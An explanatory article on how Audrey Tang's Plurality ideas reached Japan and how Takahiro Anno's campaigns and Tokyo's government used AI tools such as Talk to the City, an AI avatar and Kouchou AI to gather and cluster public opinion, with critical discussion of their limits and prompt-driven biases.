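# Audrey Tang's Influence in Japan and Takahiro Anno's Plurality Movement

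## Audrey Tang's audience in Japan and the route to Takahiro Anno

Audrey Tang is a Taiwanese programmer who joined the cabinet in 2016 as Taiwan's first digital minister. According to *Understanding Plurality*, an interview on the website of the Japanese software company Cybozu, Tang began programming at eight, left junior high school, founded a startup in Silicon Valley at 19 and later advised Apple. Since 2020 Tang has had a following in Japan among readers, engineers and city officials.

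Takahiro Anno is a Japanese AI engineer, entrepreneur and science-fiction novelist. He ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024, at 33, without party backing, and lost. In May 2025, he announced his own party, Team Mirai ("Team Future") (The Japan Times, 2025). Schneier and Sanders (2026) write in *Rewiring Democracy Now* that Anno has credited Tang's work in Taiwan as an inspiration, though he also thinks that one of Tang's platforms there has declined.

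Plurality is the idea that connects them. Tang and Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft, use the word for technology that supports cooperation across social and cultural difference. It is also the title of the book they wrote with a community of contributors, published in English on 20 May 2024. The name is a response to "singularity", the predicted point at which machine intelligence surpasses that of humans. That prediction describes one future for everyone, while Tang and Weyl start from the fact that people disagree and live differently, and ask what tools would let them work together anyway. In the Cybozu interview, Tang's advice for meeting someone who disagrees is to "build a bridge" and use the disagreement as energy for change.

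### Broadcasting and broad listening

Broad listening was the part of Plurality that caught on in Japan. It means using software to gather and organise many people's opinions so that a decision-maker can understand them. It is the reverse of broadcasting, in which one person speaks to many.

Hirokazu Nishio, who works at Cybozu and did more than anyone to explain the book in Japanese, set out the need for it in a December 2023 note for colleagues, *Plurality and Cybozu*. Nishio (2023) wrote that technologies for copying and delivering information have made it much easier for one person to reach a crowd but do little to help one person hear the crowd's answer. Nishio illustrated the problem with a cartoon of three cases. In the first, a speaker broadcasts to many people. In the second, someone asks many people for their opinions in the usual way, and the replies overwhelm whoever receives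 them. In the third, technology condenses the crowd's replies before they reach the listener.

Nishio took the drawing from his earlier argument about organisations. In a talk in Tokyo in July 2024, he argued that organisations became hierarchical because they grew too large for one person to follow, and that large language models will reduce the need for those layers. On this view, broad listening increases a leader's capacity to listen. It is not a way of counting votes, and its definition does not require the leader to act on what they hear.

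### How Tang found readers in Japan

Tang's reputation in Japan dates from the first months of the pandemic. In March 2020 Tang sent a pull request to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's COVID-19 website, whose code was public. A pull request is a proposed edit to a shared document or program on GitHub, a site where programmers work on code together, and the owner can accept or reject it. Yuriko Koike, the governor of Tokyo, publicly thanked Tang for helping with the translation. Nishio's *Yuriko Koike and Audrey Tang* records the reactions, including one commenter's remark that the correction was only a single character long but that it was "a big message" for a Taiwanese minister to make it.

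In *DIGITAL SOCIAL INNOVATION*, a 2021 lecture for the Tokyo government, Tang described Taiwan's Covid-19 strategy as fast, fair and fun. When people with time to queue were buying up all the masks, members of g0v, a Taiwanese community of volunteer programmers, built a map of pharmacy stocks in under three days. The government updated the map's figures every 30 seconds. People without a smartphone could ring a free hotline. One caller complained that a boy had received pink masks while his classmates had navy blue ones, and officials then wore pink masks at a press conference. Tang closed the lecture, about three years before the book *Plurality* appeared, by remarking that people say the singularity is near, but plurality is already here.

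Not all of Tang's admirers in Japan shared Tang's enthusiasm for transparency. The questions after the lecture came from tourism businesses. In the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *DX についてオードリー・タン氏への Q＆A*, the first questioner cited a Japanese proverb that fish do not live in clear water. The questioner said that digital systems make everything visible, and that many Japanese suspect an organisation with no irregularities becomes tense and works badly.

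The main book of this period was the 2020 interview volume *オードリー・タン デジタルとAIの未来を語る* ("Audrey Tang Talks About the Future of Digital Technology and AI"). According to Audible's listing for the audio edition, it draws on more than 20 hours of interviews. The blurb describes Taiwan as the only place to contain COVID-19 in 2020. That was an exaggeration, since New Zealand had contained it too, but it shows how Japanese publishers presented Tang. The book opens with the pandemic and Tang's upbringing, then turns to digital democracy, under the heading of a society in which anyone can contribute to policy, and to education, where the theme is learning to think like a programmer. The AI chapter is subtitled "digital exists for people", and the last chapter is a message to Japan.

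Tang later named the idea in that subtitle "assistive intelligence". The clearest account of it is in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Atsushi OSANAI and MBA students*, which records a meeting with part-time students, evidently from Waseda University, in the months when ChatGPT was new. Tang told them that 20 people can become friends by spending a day together, but that this is very hard for 200 and impossible for 2,000, because the brain cannot keep up with more than about 150 people at once. AI, Tang said, has no such limit and can translate one person's context into another's. Tang gave the example of spending a childhood year in Germany, fluent in written Mandarin but suddenly unable to read the street signs. Tang said assistive technology is meant to make up for that kind of deficit, not to make anybody superhuman.

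Broad listening follows the same reasoning. One person can attend to only a small number of others, so AI is given the job of carrying meaning between people. The reasoning also limits AI's role. Tang later said that AI may take over work in which a person merely moves something from one machine to another, but that in exchanges between people it should at most help, "like wearing glasses". More recently, Tang compared a "human in the loop" of an AI system to a hamster in a wheel, which gets exercise but does not steer, and proposed putting AI in the loop of humanity instead. Whether a tool meets that standard depends on who decides what after the software has done its sorting, which the slogan does not specify.

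Other books followed, including another interview volume that, Tang told the MBA students, came out in Japan before Taiwan. Chie Kuzuu, an editor at the Tokyo publisher Shobunsha, had read one called *Au* and wrote to Tang asking for a line or two of praise to print on the paper band of a book about media fans. The letter, *Request for recommendation comments for a book*, is slight evidence, but it shows that an editor expected Tang's name to help sell a book on another subject. The students had all read Tang in Japanese before the meeting. One of them said that the Japanese government was having trouble promoting My Number, the national identity number and card, because some people feared being monitored or tracked, and asked how to introduce such a technology without raising those fears. Tang answered that a new system has to be both safer and more convenient than the old one, and that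 people who criticize it must see their suggestions reach the next version within a couple of months.

Nobody appears to have measured the size of this audience. Neither Audible's listing nor Tang's own accounts give sales, and a following that included a governor, business students and a book editor may have been influential without being large. That following lasted into 2025. SayIt (2025), the archive where Tang publishes transcripts, includes a March 2025 interview with the Japanese publisher Nikkei BP. That spring, *Audrey Tang*, a feature in the city government's Tokyo Updates, announced Tang as a speaker at the city's startup conference. The media artist Yoichi Ochiai, introducing Tang on another occasion, called *Plurality* "incredibly fascinating".

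### The draft translation and its community

Working through *Plurality*, a long book of political theory, took a community, and Nishio was at its centre. In *Plurality Japanese translation*, Nishio writes that his project was meant both to translate the book into Japanese and to give people a reason to gather and discuss it. The group worked openly on a shared wiki and had 44 participants by July 2024.

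Nishio is the main source for what follows, but he is not neutral. He is a credited editor of the original book, Weyl and Tang's *⿻ 數位 Plurality* (2024), and he later helped Anno's campaign. His notes are valuable because he dated them and wrote them close to the events.

The translators could begin early because the authors had given up copyright in the manuscript under the CC0 licence. When Cybozu's publishing arm, Cybozu-shiki Books, offered to publish a printed Japanese edition, it still wanted a signed contract giving it permission. In *サイボウズ式ブックス出版協力*, Nishio records a message asking Weyl what to do, since nobody needs permission to use a CC0 text but the publisher would feel safer with a signature. In July 2024 Nishio expected the printed edition by the end of that year, but Tang later gave the date as early May 2025.

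Besides translating, Nishio tried to connect Plurality to Japanese ideas. In his July 2024 talk, he said that many people still found it hard to understand, and he thought this connection would help. One of his arguments was that a leader in Japan has to find a way to hear anonymous voices, because most Japanese people do not want to give opinions under their real names. Citing the management writer Erin Meyer, he said that Japan's culture is hierarchical but also strongly values consensus.

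His other comparison was with the KJ method, which the Japanese scholar Jiro Kawakita developed for making sense of large amounts of written material. The user writes each observation on a slip of paper, groups the few slips that seem close, and then combines those small groups into larger ones. Kawakita insisted on this order because someone who starts with big headings and files every slip under them learns nothing new, having chosen the headings before reading the slips. The same risk applies to broad listening. Software that sorts citizens' comments under headings a ministry chose in advance would save the ministry time, but it could hide opinions that nobody there had thought of.

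### From a reader to a candidate, May and June 2024

On 13 May 2024 Anno wrote to Nishio that he had read the Japanese translation and found it helpful. The English edition was still a week from publication and the printed Japanese edition about a year away, so Anno had read the volunteers' draft. Without the open licence, he would probably have had no Japanese text to read that month.

By Nishio's account, he introduced Anno the same day to Haruyuki Seki, the founder of the civic-technology group Code for Japan and an adviser to the Tokyo government. Tang had known Seki since the pull request of 2020. They met on 23 May. In the online chat that followed, Seki brought up Talk to the City, an open-source tool from the AI Objectives Institute that extracts opinions from text, groups similar ones and shows them on a map. Anno thought it sounded "really interesting". Nishio already knew of it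 but had left it alone because it looked like too much trouble.

Nishio showed his own analysis, which sorted 110,000 anonymous people into clusters by their political opinions. It worked like Polis, a consultation tool that Taiwan has used, which needs each person's opinions as numbers. Anno asked whether Nishio could try the same with ordinary written language collected during a campaign. He also wanted to see the method applied to about 20,000 comments that the public had sent the government about AI. That made Nishio curious about how Talk to the City handled sentences, and on 30 May he ran it on the public comments about AI and copyright. Seki presented the result at an event the next day, along with Nishio's cartoon of broad listening. The cartoon later appeared in Anno's manifesto and on television.

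Anno announced his candidacy on 6 June, 24 days after his first message to Nishio. His statement, which Nishio preserves, took its central idea from the book. Anno said elections had been a time for candidates to broadcast their views, and he wanted to use this one to hear what people think. He also proposed using My Number cards to guarantee one vote per person in direct votes, and promised to release his campaign's software as open source.

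Anno had consulted Tang before the announcement, and he quoted Tang's reply. Tang liked how Anno combined broad listening, the My Number system and the spirit of open source, and that he was saying "We can change for the better" rather than protesting. The endorsement was useful for a candidate few voters had heard of. It was perhaps awkward for the incumbent, Koike, who had met Tang in Taiwan that February and whom Weyl had once described to Nishio as another of Tang's fans.

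Tang has since told the story several times, and the versions differ. In 2024 Tang wrote that broad listening "resonated" with Anno, who decided to run after a video conversation with Tang. By 2025 Tang no longer mentioned the conversation and said only that Anno read *Plurality* and decided to run for office. In 2026 Tang said that Anno read the book, decided to act on it in politics, and only then called to say that nobody knew him and that he had no party support.

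The dates are compatible with the outline of all three. Anno read a draft of the book and spoke to Tang before he announced, but the dates do not show whether either event made him run. Nishio does not record when Anno decided to run, and the video call is undated. Anno's question about campaign data suggests that he was already planning a campaign in late May. He may have had one in mind when he first wrote to Nishio, in which case he was a prospective candidate looking for a method and found one in the book.

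Anno's own account of his aims fits that reading at least as well as Tang's. In a campaign interview that Nishio summarises in *Interview with Takahiro Anno*, he spoke of broad listening, but also of more efficient government, economic growth, better healthcare and disaster prevention through AI, support for childcare, and Tokyo's competitiveness. An AI engineer could hold all of those ambitions without having read Tang and Weyl. The announcement likewise based his candidacy on his experience as an engineer, entrepreneur and author. Tang's influence on how Anno ran is much easier to establish than any influence on his decision to run. The language of broad listening came from the book, and people from the community around the draft helped him turn the idea into working software.

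The campaign in turn changed how that community understood the book. Nishio had been helping to edit and translate *Plurality* for months, but he admitted in *I have a better understanding of the Tokyo gubernatorial race* that he "didn't really get it in May" when he read its warning that digital technology threatens to tear free societies apart. He understood the warning better after watching the election. Tang and Weyl have since added the Japanese stories, including Anno's, to the book.

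## How Anno's 2024 campaign for Tokyo governor collected and used opinions

Anno announced his candidacy on 6 June 2024, a month before polling day on 7 July. In a later talk, which Shoto (2025) summarised in *Colab Conf*, he described his method as a cycle of three steps. Campaigners first listen, by gathering opinions from the internet and displaying them so that people can take them in. They then refine those opinions into practical proposals with the public's help. Finally, they communicate the proposals and start again. In 2024 the team used Talk to the City for listening, GitHub for refining and an avatar called AI Anno for communicating.

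Nishio (2024), who helped with the listening, argued in a lecture at Cybozu's research arm on 14 June that a century of one-way mass media has left people unsure that anybody wants to hear from them. He thought repetition matters because when a candidate publishes what he has heard, people see that he was listening and write better comments the next time. The 17-day official campaign was too short to show whether Nishio was right.

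### How Talk to the City turns posts into a map

The team collected opinions from public quote posts on X, in which users republished Anno's posts and added comments. It then removed offensive posts using the Perspective API, a Google service that scores how abusive a text is. This left 1,191 posts, according to Nishio (2024), in *Designing for Plurality*. All came from people who already knew of Anno and cared enough to comment.

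Talk to the City splits the job of summarising posts into smaller steps, rather than giving them all to a chatbot and asking for a summary. Nishio explained in a lecture that the chatbot approach might work badly because language models learn to summarise from examples such as a paper and its abstract, where a single author has written an orderly text. A crowd's posts come from many people who write in different ways.

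First, a language model rewrites each post as one or more short, readable opinions, depending on how many points the post makes. The default model at the time was GPT-3.5-turbo, and its instructions included a few worked examples. When Nishio tested the tool on the government's AI and copyright comments in May, it extracted 5,957 opinions from 2,013 people.

The software then converts each opinion into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In an invented example, someone writes, "Good luck! The last bus on my street leaves at nine, and don't get me started on nurseries." The model extracts two opinions from this post, the first and third in the table, and the other two from other people's posts. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two for simplicity.

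| Invented opinion | Invented vector |
|---|---|
| Buses should run later at night | (0.9, 0.1) |
| Tokyo needs more night buses | (0.8, 0.2) |
| There are too few nursery places | (0.1, 0.9) |
| Waiting lists for day care are too long | (0.2, 0.8) |

The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To calculate it, the software multiplies the vectors together number by number, adds up the results, and divides the total by the product of the vectors' lengths. A result of 1 means that the vectors point the same way. The two bus opinions score 0.99, while the first bus opinion and the first nursery opinion score only 0.22. The software would therefore put the bus opinions in one group and the nursery opinions in another, even without being given transport and childcare as topics.

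For real data, a package called BERTopic groups the opinions. Nishio explains in *Talk to the City* that it looks for clusters of different densities, so a group can contain either near-identical opinions or more loosely related ones. Another technique, UMAP, reduces the vectors to two dimensions for the map. To label a group, the software finds words that are common inside it and rare elsewhere. In the example, "bus" would score highly, but "Tokyo" would not if it appeared in every group. A language model then writes a short commentary on each group.

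On the finished map, each dot is an opinion, and opinions with similar meanings lie near one another. Readers can open the clusters that interest them. The campaign published its first report, on reactions to Anno's candidacy, on 12 June. Anno said the report gave him a more concrete picture of what interested and worried people about him.

Talk to the City is better at finding what people are talking about than at finding which side has more support. If a fifth person in the invented example had written "Night buses waste public money", that opinion's vector would probably lie near those of the first two, because all three are about the same subject, and the software might group an opponent of night buses with their supporters. Polis can find out who sides with whom because it records whether each person agrees, disagrees or is neutral on a series of statements, but Nishio noted that people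 tire of voting when there are too many statements.

The size of a cluster also does not show how many Tokyo residents hold a view. Anno told Schneier and Sanders that the users of such tools may be self-selected and that the AI may represent them incompletely. He therefore uses the tools to find a wide range of views, not to count votes. The AI Objectives Institute's *Talk to the City* included among its research questions whether current language models were reliable enough to help.

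Nishio compared this way of grouping opinions with Jiro Kawakita's KJ method. He argued that Talk to the City also avoids ready-made headings, because a machine groups the opinions, and he called it an easy way to get some of the KJ method's benefits.

Nishio did not think the software could replace the method of arranging slips of paper by hand. The software groups opinions whose vectors point in nearly the same direction, and he suspected that a person arranging slips does something different, though he was not sure. He suggested giving the same material to a person and to the software and comparing the results. The software also has biases, because the model that makes the vectors was trained on other people's writing, which determines what it treats as similar, and because somebody has to choose how fine the groups should be.

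Nishio raised a more practical problem with Anno in September 2024. People who looked at the map, a scatterplot, had nowhere to meet and discuss it. They could only post on X with the campaign's hashtag and hope someone noticed. In *Putting a place where good discussions can take place after visualization*, Nishio compares this to receiving information one way from a television. He and Anno had spotted a cluster about voice data on one map and had an excited conversation about whether people have rights over their own voices. Nishio thought conversations like that were the main purpose and the map was only a starting point.

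### The manifesto on GitHub

Anno posted his manifesto on GitHub and invited the public to propose changes by pull request, the method Tang had once used to change Tokyo's COVID-19 website. GitHub displayed the old and new wording together, other users could comment, and Anno decided whether to adopt the new wording.

The team published running lists of changes to the manifesto, then a full list of changes between versions 1.0 and 2.0. It also set up an AI system to write articles about the updates, according to Nishio (2024) in *Digest of Anno team blog in 2024 Tokyo gubernatorial election*. Voters could therefore follow the manifesto's progress without learning to use GitHub, though they still needed GitHub to propose a change.

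In the talk that Shoto summarised, Anno said that the campaign had received more than 100 pull requests in 15 days and accepted about 85. Schneier and Sanders say that 87 were accepted, some of them technical updates with little bearing on policy. The acceptance rate may have been high because the people who took the trouble to edit his manifesto already liked it. Anno acknowledged that GitHub had limited participation to a technical minority, so his team later built Idobata, a chatbot that files proposed changes on users' behalf.

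When Schneier and Sanders asked Anno for a meaningful change that came from the public, he cited public funding for a vaccine that pregnant women take to protect their babies from respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which can cause pneumonia in infants. A GitHub user proposed the funding in July 2024, and Anno added it to his platform within a day.

Officials were still working on this change when Schneier and Sanders' article of 11 January 2026 said it had become national policy nineteen months later. Their figure cannot be right, because nineteen months after July 2024 is February 2026. An expert panel had discussed the change in November 2025, with the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *小児におけるRSウイルス感染症の予防について* (2025) as its briefing paper, and the ministry presented draft rules the following February. Routine vaccination, mostly at public expense, was due to begin on 1 April 2026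 (Jiji Press, *Japan to Begin Regular RSV Vaccinations*, 2026), nearly 21 months after the proposal.

There is no sign that the proposal caused the policy. Pharma Japan (2026) lists an article from 8 March 2024 in which an expert urged public funding for RSV vaccines and their inclusion in the national programme, about four months before the GitHub user suggested it to Anno. Pfizer's vaccine had gone on sale in Japan by early June. Schneier and Sanders saw much of the value in the quick, visible reply, since people who see their words adopted have a reason to contribute again.

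### AI Anno

AI Anno was an animated avatar with a synthetic copy of Anno's voice. It answered questions about the manifesto at any hour, first in the comments of a YouTube livestream and later also by telephone. In a message preserved in *日記2024-06-25* (2024), the campaign described the telephone line as a way to include people who had no social media account and could not use YouTube or GitHub.

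AI Anno's answers came from the campaign's 93-page policy document. A developer of similar avatars guessed in *Technical Notes on "AI Anno" in the Tokyo Gubernatorial Election* that it used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a document for the passages most relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer from them. When the policy document did not contain enough information, AI Anno gave a fixed reply, apologising that it was still learning and could not answer. Without that rule, the model might have invented policies.

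The team could see from those unanswered questions what the manifesto did not cover. Shimizu (志水, 2024), a campaign engineer, explained how the team sorted them in *【都知事候補 #安野たかひろ #AIあんの 】GPT-4o + LangChain によるカテゴリ生成とカテゴリ分類*. The team gave the questions to the language model GPT-4o in batches of 15 and asked for about seven main categories, each with three subcategories. Because the model processed only 15 questions at a time, its categories differed from batch to batch, and the team ended up with 200 main categories.

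The team then asked GPT-4o to merge the 200 into seven categories and 21 subcategories. People checked the result and changed a few that overlapped, for example replacing "energy policy" with "nuclear power". Finally, the model assigned every question to a category, handling five at a time because it made errors when given 15. Specialists in each field wrote standard answers to the sorted questions so that AI Anno could reply to more questions. They told Shimizu that the sorting had made their work much faster.

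Kawakita might have approved of only part of this procedure. The 200 labels came from the questions, but the team had fixed the numbers seven and 21 in advance and required a subcategory for relations with other candidates. It also told the model to use "other" only when nothing else fitted. This is a sensible way to divide work among specialists, but it is close to using the ready-made headings that Kawakita warned against.

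AI Anno answered 8,600 questions in 17 days, or about 500 a day. That count doesn't measure how good the answers were or how many people asked the questions. Nishio pointed out in his lecture that a human candidate can campaign for only part of the day, and that there is no record of what voters tell him outside a railway station. Livestream comments are saved, so the team could feed them back into Talk to the City. To make it easier for future candidates to run, the team published a full postmortem on AI Anno's problems and a review of whether using GitHub had been worthwhile.

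### The result and its explanations

Anno received 154,638 votes, 2.3 per cent of the total, and finished fifth of 56 candidates. According to Nishio, this was the most votes ever won in a Tokyo governor's election by a candidate in their thirties, and also the most by a candidate without a supporting organisation or experience in elected office. High turnout made such records easier to set. It was 60.62 per cent, according to Tokyo's election commission, up from 55 per cent in 2020.

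Distrust of political parties probably helped Anno's campaign. Hasegawa (2026) finds in *2024 Tokyo Gubernatorial Election* that this distrust has increasingly favoured independents since the 1990s. In 2024 Koike won with 2.91 million votes. Shinji Ishimaru, an independent who attacked party politicians and campaigned through social media, came second with 1.65 million, ahead of Renho, whom the main opposition party supported.

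This explains why Anno could do well without a party, but not why he did better than most of the other independents. Voters who wanted to punish the parties had a more outspoken candidate in Ishimaru, who won more than ten times as many votes. Anno's support was also uneven. He came eighth in the official count for Machida, a suburban city in western Tokyo, with 2,441 votes. That was about 1.1 per cent of the vote there, half his share across Tokyo. Several independents got fewer than 300 votes in Machida.

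Scant television coverage may explain why Anno did not win more votes. After the election, he complained on the TBS programme *news23* that the media had covered nuisance candidates but not serious ones. He said his avatar should have been newsworthy because it could answer questions, unlike Koike's avatar, "AI Yuriko". *日記2024-07-10* (2024) records these remarks and a complaint from one of his voters that the mass media had not given him a single second before polling day. The voter was probably exaggerating, since the team's blog listed Anno's media appearances and coverage. The same page quotes a research group's finding that YouTube videos about each of Ishimaru, Koike and Renho drew hundreds of millions of views in total, so the leading candidates had a large advantage online too.

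Anno later worked with researchers on a study of how the seven main candidates used X. *Comparative Analysis of the Main Candidates in the 2024 Tokyo Gubernatorial Election* (Miyazaki, Toyoda et al., 2025) found large differences in what the candidates posted, their strategies and their positions in the network, but these differences do not show which strategy won votes.

Campaign volunteers also handed out flyers, visited Tokyo's islands and used a digital map to put posters on the city's 14,000 official boards. A video discussion that Nishio summarises in *Was this really the best way to elect the governor of Tokyo* credited Anno with balancing digital and conventional campaigning, and noted that his proposals were more about efficient administration than ideology. That may have made him acceptable to voters of different political loyalties.

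Few of Anno's voters can have used the listening tools themselves. Even if each of the 8,600 questions, 1,191 posts and hundred or so pull requests had come from a different person who voted for him, those people would account for only about 6 per cent of his votes. The tools could have won him support indirectly, by making an unknown candidate look competent and open to others' ideas, but nobody seems to have measured that effect.

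There is some evidence that Anno's campaign produced a good manifesto. In a talk archived by SayIt, Tang said that independent judges had ranked Anno's platform the most useful of the candidates', ahead of Koike's. Tang did not name the judges. They were probably from Waseda University's Democracy Creation Research Institute, which evaluated the parties' manifestos in 2025. Its criteria that year included civic participation, and if it used the same ones in 2024, a manifesto that the public had helped to edit would have had an advantage.

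### Liquitous's objection

Soon after the vote, someone at Liquitous, a Japanese civic-technology company, questioned how new the campaign's methods were. In a post that Nishio preserves in *Linquitous*, they wrote that the company's participation platform, Liqlid, already served municipalities across Japan with almost the same technology, including tools for grouping comments and hiding abusive ones. They reassured Anno's admirers that what they wanted already existed. Liquitous had once considered promoting its technology through politics, but had chosen to introduce it quietly as a business.

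The company was defending its own product, but its argument had merit. Anno had not invented Talk to the City or GitHub, but it was unusual for a candidate to use them on his own manifesto, in public, during an election.

The post also raised the question of whether more efficient technology can or should shorten a democratic process. According to the post, democracy's problems also lie in how the process works and how much room it leaves for people to take part. Nishio's complaint about the map supports this. The software could group more than a thousand posts, but the campaign had not given the people who wrote them a place to talk to one another. The tools also didn't determine what should happen to a proposal after Anno accepted it. Because he lost, the Tokyo government had no obligation to act on any of the 87 changes.

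## Broad listening in government and party policymaking after 2024

On 13 November 2024, four months after losing to Koike, Anno became an adviser to GovTech Tokyo, which works with her metropolitan government on its digital services. Koike announced the appointment in her press conference slides of 22 November, along with his first task, a public call for ideas for Tokyo's long-term strategy. She told the metropolitan assembly that she wanted to use broad listening in many parts of government, and that the strategy would be the test case.

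### Tokyo's 2050 strategy

The government asked people what they wanted Tokyo to be like in the 2050s. They could post an answer on X with a hashtag, fill in a Google form, or send an email or letter. The call opened on 22 November and was due to close on 13 December, but the government extended it by a week. Nishio records in *シン東京2050ブロードリスニング* that officials used Talk to the City and published an interim report online while people could still contribute. By then they had received 11,622 replies, from which the software had extracted 12,102 opinions. The final count was 27,915 replies.

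In slides for the Cabinet Secretariat, which supports Japan's prime minister, Anno wrote that the new process had brought in 100 times as many comments, cut weeks of manual work to a day, and been open about its methods, since Tokyo published its prompts. The first figure is plausible, because Tokyo's conventional consultation on the draft strategy in early 2025 received 261 submissions, less than a hundredth of the earlier total. But posting a hope for the 2050s on X is much easier than commenting on a long government draft. The government also answered the people who commented on the draft, printing a response beside a summary of their points, though some responses had little substance. Someone who wanted a metropolitan children's centre in the Tama area was told only that officials would keep the idea for future reference.

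The clearest change to the strategy was in its headings. The metropolitan government's account of the process lists the policy fields it split or added after the analysis.

| Field in the previous strategy | Fields in the 2050 strategy |
|---|---|
| Children | Children; child-rearing |
| Safety and security | Urban resilience; disaster preparedness; neighbourhood safety; medical care |
| Urban functions | Town planning and housing; infrastructure and transport |
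| Culture and entertainment | Culture and entertainment; tourism |
| No separate field | Young people |

Anno thought officials had overlooked support for young people as an issue. He also thought the new fields were closer to how residents think, since "safety" had covered both earthquakes and burglary. Kawakita would probably have approved, because the government changed its original headings after reading what people wrote.

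It is harder to tell whether any policy changed. In its account, the government places summaries of opinions next to related parts of the strategy, but doesn't identify which parts officials wrote or changed because of them. Some of the pairings are odd. One summary describes worries that foreign tourists are crowding residents out, and the strategies listed beside it include more tourism, more night-time tourism and making Tokyo the world's best city for food. The final strategy includes a promise to work on tourists' manners and their relations with residents, but also a target of 40 million foreign visitors a year by 2035.

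The map in 東京都's *2050東京戦略 ポケット版* (2025), the strategy's pocket edition, has two clusters about starting the school day later, but the booklet's pages on education do not mention the idea. Officials had also excluded anything that only the national government could decide, such as taxation and electoral systems.

According to the same booklet, about 40 per cent of contributors were under 40. The booklet presents the revised policy fields as matching residents' concerns, but the government's notes define "residents" as everyone who replied, wherever they lived.

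### Digital Democracy 2030 and Kouchou AI

Anno launched Digital Democracy 2030 in January 2025, while Tokyo was finishing its analysis. His slides set out three aims, each with its own open-source software. The first was to improve broad listening, with software that built on Talk to the City. The second was to turn public opinion into policy, through a platform where large numbers of people could deliberate online. The third was to make political money transparent, with a dashboard showing where politicians' funds come from and where they go. Philanthropic donations paid for the project, and Anno presented it as politically neutral.

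Kouchou AI came out of the first aim. *Kouchou* is the word Japanese local governments use for hearing residents' views. Anno announced the code in March 2025, and *public information AI* (Nishio, 2025) lists the features he described. People who could not program would be able to upload a spreadsheet of comments, and the software would defend against "majority attacks", presumably attempts to swamp a consultation.

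The software extracts and groups opinions much as Talk to the City does, but arranges the groups in two levels, so a reader can open a broad group and find narrower ones inside. The user chooses how many groups each level has. A language model labels the small groups, uses those labels to write labels for the large groups, and then summarises the whole collection. The user can rewrite the instructions for extracting, labelling and summarising.

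The instructions given to Kouchou AI's language model can distort what voters meant. During the upper house election campaign of July 2025, Nishio used Kouchou AI to analyse the questions that voters had put to AI Anno. The default prompt was to extract opinions, and Nishio (2025) reports in *AI anna→Public hearing AI* that the model did so even though the texts were questions. For example, suppose a voter asks, "Will you lower the consumption tax?" and the software records, "The consumption tax should be lowered." The voter may have been hoping that the answer was no, but on the finished map that dot would look the same as one from a voter who wanted a tax cut.

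Nishio's remedy was to decide what to look for before each analysis. He wanted only criticisms from posts on X, only questions from the messages to AI Anno, and only the underlying problem from proposed changes to the manifesto. This was tedious because he had to rewrite the worked examples in the prompt as well as the instructions. In *Regular Hearing AI Development* (2025), Nishio suggested letting users choose from a few ready-made sets of prompts, since changing all four prompts at once might be too difficult for them.

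### The Hiroshima trial

Hiroshima Prefecture's AI lab tested how much the prompt affects Kouchou AI's results. 江盛, 大島 and colleagues describe the trial in *2025 年度 AI ラボ年次報告書*. The lab used 4,924 posts on X about the November 2025 election for governor of Hiroshima and 2,953 free-text answers to a prefectural survey about what digital technology could do for Hiroshima. The survey answers ranged from a few words to 3,000 characters. The lab processed each collection with GPT-4o, using both the default prompt and one that staff had written for the purpose, and compared the results. It also asked staff whether the tool had saved them time.

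Each analysis took about 15 minutes, while one employee said that sorting 3,000 comments and preparing a report used to take several days. The staff-written prompts were also much better at ignoring irrelevant posts. The default prompt had taken a news headline quoted in an advertisement for foreign-exchange trading and listed it as the "opinion" that three newcomers were contesting the election. It had also turned a survey answer of "I don't know" into a request for more details. The staff-written prompts removed both errors.

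The choice of prompt also changed what the results seemed to be about. With the default prompt, 16 of the 20 main labels contained the word "digital", which was of little use in a survey about digital technology. With the staff's prompt, only six did, and the labels referred to topics such as transport, shopping and health.

One survey answer read, in full, "Applying for bulky rubbish collection". The default prompt turned this into a statement that people need information about applying. The staff's prompt turned it into a wish for the prefecture to digitise applications and make them easy. Nobody can know which, if either, the writer meant. 江盛 and colleagues use this example to warn that the software can alter residents' opinions and that the user's intentions can affect the result.

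The reprinted prompt may explain how this happened. In it, staff told the model that it was responsible for planning Hiroshima's digital policies and asked for summaries that made clear the benefits people had felt from digitalisation. Their department promotes digital services and had, perhaps without meaning to, asked the software to find support for them. Several labels in the prefecture's published results match those produced with the staff's prompt.

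The grouping also had faults. One large group combined disaster information with tourism, and another contained several small groups with nearly identical labels about digital help for older people. The lab recommended checking the original comments and publishing the prompts and model name so that outsiders could test the analysis.

The trial is better evidence of speed than of accuracy. The lab compared the software's outputs with one another and picked out examples, but it did not compare them with people's independent sorting of the same comments, which is roughly what Nishio had proposed in 2024. The time saved is a staff estimate. Members of Digital Democracy 2030 helped set up the software and advised on the survey, so the trial was not independent. The prefecture said it would share the survey results with its departments for reference and consider using the method elsewhere.

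### Idobata

Idobata, the chatbot that turns a conversation about the manifesto into a proposed change on GitHub, serves the second aim, turning opinion into policy. It made proposing changes easier. According to Schneier and Sanders, version 1.0 of Team Mirai's manifesto received about 9,700 suggestions, compared with a little over 100 for Anno's manifesto the year before. The bot filed 98 per cent of them. The party accepted 348 suggestions, 190 of them through the bot.

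By these figures, the bot filed about 9,500 suggestions and the party accepted 2 per cent of them. The other 158 accepted changes came from about 194 suggestions made without the bot, an acceptance rate of about 81 per cent. This second rate is much less certain, because a small rounding error in the 98 per cent figure would greatly change the number of suggestions made without the bot. If the bot's true share was 97.5 per cent, there were about 243 such suggestions and the party accepted 65 per cent of them. If its share was slightly above 98 per cent, the party may have accepted nearly all of them. In either case, a suggestion made without the bot was at least 30 times as likely to be accepted as one made through it.

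That does not prove that people who used the chatbot had worse ideas. Those who still edited the manifesto directly may have included party members and experienced contributors correcting technical details, as some had in 2024. Many chatbot users probably raised the same problems as each other, and a party can adopt each idea only once.

The chatbot led to 190 changes to the manifesto, more than twice as many as Anno accepted by every route in 2024, but about 9,300 other suggestions made through it were not adopted. Reading all 9,700 suggestions at two minutes each would take more than 300 hours, in the middle of an election campaign. This is the second case in Nishio's cartoon, where the replies overwhelm whoever asked for them. Contributors were also less likely to succeed, with about a one in fifty chance through the chatbot, whereas in 2024 someone who took the trouble to propose a change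 would usually see it accepted.

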